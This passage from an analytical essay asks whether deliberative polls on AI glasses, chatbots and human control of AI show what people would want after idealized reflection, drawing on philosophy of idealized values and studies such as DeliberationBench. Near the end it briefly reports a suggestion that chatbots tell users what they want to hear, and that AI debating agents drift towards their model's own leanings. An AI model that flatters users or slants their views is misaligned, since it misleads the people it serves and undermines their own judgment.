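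Assigning people to groups at random is supposed to prevent like-minded groups, but it can't do so when almost everyone agrees. Only 8.5% of Americans opposed user-directed capture at the start. The chance that a random group of ten contained no opponent at all is therefore

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 41%.

In about four out of ten groups, nobody would have argued against the proposal out of conviction. The platform still displayed the arguments against it, but a written argument is easier to dismiss than a person who believes it. The American result on user-directed capture is therefore more open to this objection than the Indian result on autonomous capture.

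People can also move towards an extreme because they have learned something. Luskin and colleagues point out that in everyday life inattention and ignorance keep many opinions close to the middle. Someone who has never thought about AI glasses may rate autonomous capture at 4, then at 2 after learning that it involves recording strangers. The direction of movement alone can't distinguish this person from one who just wanted to fit in.

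There is little sign that privileged participants dominated the American glasses forum. Men's and women's average ratings didn't differ significantly before or after deliberation. Ratings differed by education on one proposal before deliberation and on seven afterwards, whereas they would have become more alike if the better educated had persuaded the others. The evidence on education is weak because the groups with the least education were small.

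Goyal and colleagues suggest another way to detect real reconsideration, by checking whether people change places when ranked by their support for a proposal. Suppose three participants rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but kept their order, which could be mere conformity. If they end at 6, 4 and 5, the spread is the same, but the former sceptic is now the keenest supporter. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when everybody keeps their place and falls as people change places. It was lower among participants than in the comparison group on 97% of the questions in the 2022 forum and 93% in the 2023 forum.

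This shows that deliberation did more than move everyone towards the average, but it doesn't rule out group pressure. If discussion led some groups to support a proposal and others to oppose it, people's relative positions in the whole sample would change even if everyone had simply followed their own group.

Goyal and colleagues' evidence from an earlier forum at American colleges, which wasn't about AI, suggests that groups do influence their members' opinions. They used an AI model to label 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions. The more support people voiced for a proposal in a group, the more the group's opinion moved towards it. Even members who hadn't spoken on the subject moved, though less. The link between voiced support and opinion change was stronger when speakers justified their views, but not when they offered new information. This suggests that people weren't only conforming,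 since the quality of the reasons shouldn't matter much if they were. But the researchers didn't decide who said what, so the good reasons may have come mostly from confident speakers whom others would have followed anyway.

### A few hours of discussion, and what comes after

Participants in the online "weekend" forums discussed AI in small groups for about two hours or less on average. Dividing the total small-group hours reported by Gelauff and colleagues by the number of participants gives about 2.0 hours per person for the 2023 chatbot forum, out of 3.8 scheduled, and 1.7 for the glasses forum in both countries, out of 5 scheduled. These averages include people who left early and exclude the sessions with experts and any reading at home. The glasses groups had about eleven people present at a time, so each person could speak for less than ten minutes on average.

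Even a short discussion can teach people something, though participants in the glasses forum seem to have learned the vocabulary of AI better than the technology. The share of Americans who could correctly describe "frontier AI" rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But only 47.2% could say how AI models learn, up from 40.0%, and only 13.4% knew what data the models use, up from 12.0%. This knowledge may be enough for people to judge whether they want strangers to record them, but it is a poor basis for judging how reliable AI will be in ten years.

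The lab's reports on these forums include no later survey, so they can't show whether people still wanted to direct their glasses six months afterwards. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin et al., 2024) is among the studies of how long the effects of other deliberative polls last. But opinions about AI may fade or change faster than most because the products change quickly.

Participants might return to their old opinions because group pressure had produced the new ones, but also because they had forgotten the arguments or gone back to friends and media that never mentioned them. Lasting change doesn't prove reflection either, since people also keep opinions out of habit. A later survey would reveal more if it also asked people to give the best argument on each side. Those who kept their opinion and could still explain the case against it would be better evidence of considered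 judgment than those who only remembered which side they were on.

### Checks that would separate reflection from procedure

Gelauff and colleagues note that online platforms let organisers repeat a deliberation with different people while changing the agenda, experts, reading or moderation. The briefing is the obvious thing to vary first. Organisers could give half the groups a version that begins with the dangers of autonomous glasses, and the other half one that presents the same facts but begins with their uses. If the two halves ended with similar opinions, that would suggest the difference in presentation had little effect on the results.

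This would require a larger sample than most of the AI polls have had. Suppose individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 3 points on the scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point between the two briefings. By a standard rule of thumb, they need about

16 × 3² ÷ 0.5² = 576 people

for each version, and more if members of the same group influence one another. The American glasses poll had 319 participants in total.

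Rival sponsors could test more than the order of the arguments. Meta and a privacy organisation could each pay for a poll on AI glasses, with its own questions and experts plus a few questions written jointly. If participants in both polls came to want control over recording, Meta's involvement would no longer be a good explanation. If they agreed on that but the privacy organisation's participants also wanted to keep the glasses out of schools, this would show what Meta's agenda had left out. The organisers should recruit for both polls together and assign participants at random, since otherwise people who distrust Meta would choose the other poll.

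Researchers could look for group pressure in the data they already have. If ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and people join groups of ten at random, the group averages will have a standard deviation of about 0.95 by chance alone. If the averages vary much more than that after deliberation, something within the groups caused the extra variation. It might have been a persuasive argument that only some groups heard, but the result would still depend partly on which group a person happened to join, so it wouldn't reliably show what the public as a whole would conclude.

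A repeated panel would go further by bringing the same people back a few months later in new groups. People who had adopted their first group's opinion would probably move again, towards the second group's. Those who had found their own reasons should be steadier, or at least change only when they hear something new. The organisers could survey everyone just before the second event, which would also measure how much of the first change had lasted. They should survey the comparison group at the same time, because opinions about AI can shift a lot in a few months without any deliberation.

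## From considered judgments to idealized reflection

Even a flawless deliberative poll would show only what people think after a weekend. A longer argument is needed to get from there to what they would want after idealized reflection:

1. What people reflectively want is whatever they would want after idealized reflection.
2. Deliberation improves people's information and reasoning and exposes them to other views.
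3. If opinion moves in one direction over a weekend, it would move in the same direction under still better conditions.
4. The question that participants answered is the question at issue.
5. The group's result speaks for the wider public.

Conclusion: if participants come to want human control more, the public would probably want it after idealized reflection.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed, but the polls would no longer support it through this argument.

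### What the ideal conditions would be

People often want things only because they are mistaken about them. Loeb (1995) describes the intuition that we should set such wishes aside and consider what we would want if we knew the facts. Philosophers disagree about what else, besides our knowledge, would have to improve.

John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium" is a state in which a person has adjusted their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. Someone who thinks the most competent party should always decide, but recoils from letting AI write the criminal law, has to revise one of these views. Peter Railton sets a more demanding standard, defining a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning.

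According to Anthis and colleagues, Jürgen Habermas thought that discussion between people should allow the "unforced force of the better argument" to prevail over coercion and bargaining power. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extended idealization to humanity as a whole and proposed the result as the goal for a friendly AI. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they had more knowledge and quicker minds, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would then look for the desires on which these predictions converge.

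A deliberative weekend comes closer to some of these ideals than to others. Rules of civility and a queue for speaking are a modest attempt at Habermas's conditions. Participants can also begin the adjustments Rawls had in mind. Some of the Indian participants who had supported two incompatible settings for AI glasses may have done this when they dropped one. But nobody becomes fully informed in a weekend, or learns what they would think if they were much more intelligent.

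In Yudkowsky's version, an AI system also does the extrapolating. If it found that people would want to govern themselves, it would have to let them.

### Whether there is a single ideal verdict

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. To compare life under human government with life under an AI steward, a fully informed adviser would have to know what living each life is like. If the adviser lived them in turn, the first would affect how the second felt. Forgetting each life before starting the next would avoid this, but it would leave two separate verdicts and no one able to weigh them against each other.

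Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further worry that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". This seems especially relevant to human control. People may value running their own affairs partly because they are vulnerable, short of time, and have to live with choices whose consequences they couldn't fully foresee. A being without these limitations might find elections dull, and it isn't obvious why its opinion should settle what is good for us.

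Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, is sceptical of the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all their possible lives. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) sets out two arguments, one of which is that a person may not care about what their ideal adviser cares about. A tactless man's adviser would have to feel the discomfort the man causes his friends, but if the man lacks empathy, he may not care what the adviser wants. Somebody who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of them would.

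Rosati also argues that the adviser couldn't exist. Anyone able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from the inside would have to be so changeable that they had no character of their own, and so no basis for preferring either. Norlin replies that she shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to theories that require knowing everything, not to those that require knowing as much as the person can. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

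This more modest ideal helps the case for deliberative polls, because a calm, well-briefed participant already comes fairly close to it. But it leaves out what nobody knows yet, such as how reliable AI systems will be in 2050, which may matter more than anything in the briefing to whether humans should stay in charge.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that idealization yields one authoritative answer. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to create a world of intricate machines and ricocheting light instead of one full of happy puppies. He can't understand the machines' appeal, and can't tell whether this other self has seen something precious or gone wrong. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it would call that change brainwashing, but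 would call it insight after reading the novel.

Human control could easily be such a case. Someone who first lives under an excellent AI steward for ten years may come to find self-government pointless, while someone who first spends ten years in a lively self-governing town may find any steward unbearable. Even if each later tries the other life, they may keep their first attachment and approve of the path that led to it. On the theory Carlsmith is examining, the outcome of idealized reflection determines what is valuable for a person, so no separate fact would show which path went wrong.

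He allows that many of the possible paths may still lead to similar conclusions. For example, few of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. This suggests a weaker and more plausible first premise, that people reflectively want what most of the reasonable ways of improving their judgment would lead them to want. Polls can test a small part of this by giving groups the same arguments in different orders. If Americans who first heard about bystanders' privacy and Americans who first heard about disabled users both ended up wanting to direct their glasses, their answer would at least not depend on which topic they heard about first.

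### What participants learned

Participants in the glasses forum took a short knowledge quiz before and after deliberating. The last column of the table shows how much of the initial ignorance disappeared, using the formula

share of the gap closed = (after − before) ÷ (100% − before).

| Americans who answered correctly | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% | 56% |
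| What it means for a chatbot to hallucinate | 38.4% | 55.0% | 27% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% | 26% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% | 12% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% | 2% |

The gain on the last question could easily be due to chance (P = 0.470). The score is also strangely low for multiple choice, since blind guessing among four options would give about 25%. People may have had to tick several answers to be right. Otherwise, most of them probably shared a misconception and still held it after the weekend. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives no second score for the comparison group, so we can't rule out that some of the gains came from people looking up the answers after the first survey.

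To judge whether a doctor should approve every diagnosis made by software, people would need to know how often the software is wrong, how often doctors are wrong, and how often a doctor who checks the software makes its answer worse. The quiz covered none of this, although such questions would be easy to add.

The evidence for exposure to other views is better. A majority of the American participants said they had learned a lot about people different from them and that the platform tried to make sure groups considered opposing arguments. It is harder to say whether people reasoned better, because no question tested it. A poll could test this by showing participants a flawed argument before and after the weekend and counting how many noticed the flaw.

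### Where more information might lead

Opinion can move one way with some information and the other way with more. Imagine a town that has to choose between a human official and an AI system for some kind of decision. Each resident has a number v, the extra mistakes per hundred decisions that they would accept in order to have the human decide. For some people v is negative, because they find officials slow or intrusive. Suppose that v is spread evenly between −4 and +6. If h is the number of mistakes per hundred that residents expect from the official, and a the number they expect from the AI, a resident wants the official when

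v > h − a.

| Stage | Expected human mistakes (h) | Expected AI mistakes (a) | Residents who want the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberating | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| After a weekend on AI's errors | 5 | 8 | 90% |
| After a year, including a study of officials' errors | 10 | 8 | 40% |

A pollster who saw only the first two stages would expect near-unanimity after further reflection, and would be wrong about which side the majority takes. Nobody's values changed. The 40% who still want the official at the end are those who would accept more than two extra mistakes per hundred to have a human decide.

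The pollster went wrong here because the weekend informed people about AI but not about officials. A briefing that covered both would have made the extrapolation much safer. Extrapolation is also safer when those who learn most move furthest in the group's direction, as Fishkin and Luskin found in earlier polls. Organisers could test it by giving some groups one day, others a weekend and others three weekends. If support kept moving the same way, or levelled off, a reversal would become less likely.

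After deliberating, Americans became more opposed to glasses that record on their own, while Norwegians became more willing to let public authorities use AI. More reflection doesn't seem to strengthen or weaken the wish for human control in general, so its effect has to be extrapolated separately for each kind of decision.

Organisers can also avoid part of the extrapolation by asking participants to assume the missing fact. The Global Dialogues told people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. For those who accepted the assumption, learning that AI really had become more accurate shouldn't change the answer. But it is easier to keep to a principle when the more accurate AI is imaginary than when a real one has outperformed the local court for five years.

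### A preference that everyone in the room shares

Deliberation corrects one-sided opinions mainly by bringing together people who disagree, so it has little effect on opinions that nobody disputes. Fishkin and Luskin want every view with a significant following to get attention, but that requirement doesn't help a view with almost no following. If humans tend to favour their own kind as rulers, the people who write the briefing and sit on the expert panels probably do too.

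An all-male assembly in 1850 could have discussed votes for women politely, with accurate facts, and still agreed that only men should vote. More time for discussion might not have changed the result, because the assembly included no women. It is less clear who is missing from an assembly on human control of AI, since we don't know whether AI systems have interests that such control could harm.

But a preference isn't mistaken just because everyone shares it. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, and most parents want to raise their own children even if someone else would do it slightly better. The men of 1850 were wrong to deny women the vote because doing so wronged women, and they would have been just as wrong if only half of all men had held that view. Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias in someone's values if there is no independent truth about value. So a critic who calls the wish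 for human rule a bias has to show that it wrongs someone or rests on a false belief, or else argue that such a truth exists.

False beliefs are the easiest of these to investigate. Many people in the Global Dialogues thought humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. That reason would be weaker if AI systems turned out to have experiences of their own. Others may overestimate how merciful human judges are, an error they could correct by looking at court records. If someone knew all this, saw that human rule wronged nobody and still wanted humans in charge, it would be hard to say what they had got wrong.

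Organisers can also create the missing disagreement by asking each group to prepare the best case for government by AI, whatever its members believe, and having another group answer it. This wouldn't remove a shared human leaning, but participants would at least have to consider the arguments against it.

### Whether the question and the group are the right ones

People's views about their glasses are mainly evidence about user control, and none of the exercises has asked about a reliable AI steward. Even if a poll covered the right subject, participants would say what they want now, while Railton's theory concerns what an informed person would want for their uninformed self. After a weekend of discussion, a woman may want to give her glasses every command herself but think that her brother, who never reads the settings, would be better off with a pair that asks permission. Organizers could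 ask participants what they would recommend to someone who hadn't attended.

It isn't obvious how to combine people's views on whether AI should make some decision into one public view, even if the sample is perfect and each person reasons consistently.

| | Is AI more accurate? | Should whoever is more accurate decide? | Should AI decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person B | Yes | No | No |
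| Person C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the group accept each of the two reasons for letting AI decide, but most reject the conclusion. Suppose that further study proves AI more accurate. Person C changes sides, and the majority now favours AI. Person B still says no, because accuracy was never the objection. A poll that asks only whether AI should decide doesn't show how many opponents are like B and how many are like C, so it can't show which side would have a majority after more reflection.

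Yudkowsky's proposal relies on people's idealized wishes converging, and they may not. *CEV*, an online discussion of the idea, includes the argument that people's wishes become harder to make coherent the further we extrapolate them, so it would be better to construct a coherent will for humanity first and extrapolate afterwards. The order could matter for human control, because if people compromise first, a minority that cares intensely about self-government may give it up for something else before anyone has reflected on it for long.

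Different publics may also reach different conclusions. After deliberating, a far larger share of Indian participants than of American participants supported glasses that record on their own. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and that communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share its view of which influences on opinion are good. Even if an American poll shows exactly what Americans would want, it is therefore weak evidence about what humanity would want.

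### How far one result should move us

These doubts can be combined in one calculation. Suppose a researcher initially thinks idealized reflection is equally likely to favour or reject human control. If reflection would favour human control, the researcher puts the chance that support rises in a deliberative poll at 80%. If reflection would reject it, support might still rise for other reasons.

| What happens in the poll if idealized reflection would reject human control | How likely this is | Chance that support rises | Product |
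|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learn enough to start moving towards rejection | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| They hear more about AI's mistakes than about people's | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| They follow a leaning that the whole group shares | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Total | 100% | | 53% |

When the poll does show a rise, the probability that idealized reflection would favour human control becomes

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.53) ≈ 60%.

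The first poll raised the researcher's probability by ten points. If a second poll with the same kind of briefing and group also showed a rise, the probability would go up by less, to only about 62%, because a slanted briefing or a shared leaning would probably produce the same result twice.

Better design helps much more than repetition. If the organisers had ruled out the slanted briefing and the shared leaning, the chance of a misleading rise would be 20% instead of 53%, and a single poll would raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented, and somebody who thinks briefings are usually fair would learn more from the actual polls. But a series of similar forums with the same sponsor and platform should persuade us less than their number suggests.

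### Deliberative polls as a standard for AI's influence

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues propose using the polls to test whether conversations with AI models change people's opinions in the way that deliberation does. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on chatbots, elections, climate and energy, and taxes and benefits. About half concerned chatbots, including whether users should control how predictable a chatbot is.

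Each participant rated one set of proposals, had a written conversation with an AI model and rated the proposals again. The researchers randomly assigned about three-quarters of the participants to discuss the proposals and had the others talk about travel. This let them separate the effect of discussing the proposals from the effect of merely using a chatbot, which could change what people think about chatbots.

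The conversations on policy lasted ten minutes on average. They changed individual ratings by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after these conversations, and the association was statistically significant for both sets. The researchers found no such association after the conversations about travel. All six models had much the same effect, though participants rated some as clearly more enjoyable and convincing than others.

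This lends some support to the argument from polls to idealized reflection. Someone chatting alone with an AI model has no group to conform to, so group pressure probably isn't the main reason opinion moved as it did in the polls. The result also shows that two very different ways of informing people can move opinion in the same direction. But the association holds across many proposals and may not hold for those on user control. The models' arguments may also have come from the same public debates as the briefings. And ten minutes allows less reflection than a weekend, so the study can't show what more reflection would do.

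The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, while the conversations left the gap about where it was. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. If they are right, someone already attached to human control, or keen to hand decisions to AI, would meet less resistance from a chatbot than from a stranger.

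The benchmark seems more useful as a warning than as a target, and its creators advise against training models to score well on it. Suppose that deliberating citizens came to want more control over AI products, while people who talked to one company's model came to want less. That would be a good reason to investigate the model, and the researchers say that differences which benefit the developer are especially worrying. But it wouldn't prove manipulation, because a model that accurately explained how often doctors wrongly overrule good software might also reduce support for human review, and so score worse on the benchmark.

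The standard also goes out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They expect some of their other questions to need new polls soon, and say this is especially likely for AI.

### Simulated participants

Anthis and colleagues propose AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, and in their first experiments they simulated the people too. A language model wrote life stories for imaginary Americans, with ages, genders and jobs chosen to match the population. An agent interviewed each imaginary person and represented them in a discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafted and revised the policy.

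Researchers ran 1,000 simulated discussions among AI agents about how to govern swarms of AI agents. One idea that emerged was to require human approval for high-stakes actions. But the participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The Belgian assembly spent three weekends on its messages and still had dissenters, so these simulations are a poor guide to what people would want after hearing each other out.

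The researchers then gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. If pᵢ is the percentage that a person wanted for each priority and gᵢ the percentage in the group's final budget, the person's success is

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|.

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got four equal shares would score 80. Agents scored higher when they wrote more, spoke later in the round or stated their wishes in numbers. Whether they used structured logic or personal stories made no significant difference. This falls short of Habermas's ideal, in which the better argument should win regardless of its length or when it is made.

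When 746 real people tried the system, their discussion partners were AI agents even in the version where they spoke for themselves. They rated speaking for themselves at 7.6 out of 10, having an agent do it at 6.9, and leaving the policy to a single AI system at 6.1. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though a few complained that their agents gave in too easily. Perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between the first two options, so doubts about it don't seem to be why people preferred to speak for themselves.

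The participants' own budgets changed by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part directly and by 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it would matter more in a longer deliberation. If an agent received fifty objections to its user's opinion and the user heard none, the opinion wouldn't be the user's considered judgment, however well the agent had defended it.

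Simulated people are appealing as a route to idealized reflection because they could read every study of AI and human error and deliberate for the equivalent of a year. They could then start again with the arguments in another order, which would show whether the order affected their conclusions. But Anthis and colleagues don't intend their imaginary people as forecasts of human behaviour. They also cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings during a debate.

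Developers may have deliberately trained their models to favor human control. In its early principles for Claude, Anthropic told the model to prefer humans to be in control. If a thousand citizens simulated by such a model voted for human control, their votes might only reflect the developer's instructions.

A fair test would be to simulate the participants in a real poll before anyone publishes its results. If the simulation correctly predicted that support for directing one's own glasses would rise in the United States and stay flat in India, and that support for autonomous recording would fall sharply in India, we would have some reason to trust it on similar questions. But this would test it only on changes of opinion that happen over a weekend. To check a simulated year of reflection, researchers would need to compare its answers, on at least a few topics, with those of real people who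 had spent a year on the same questions.
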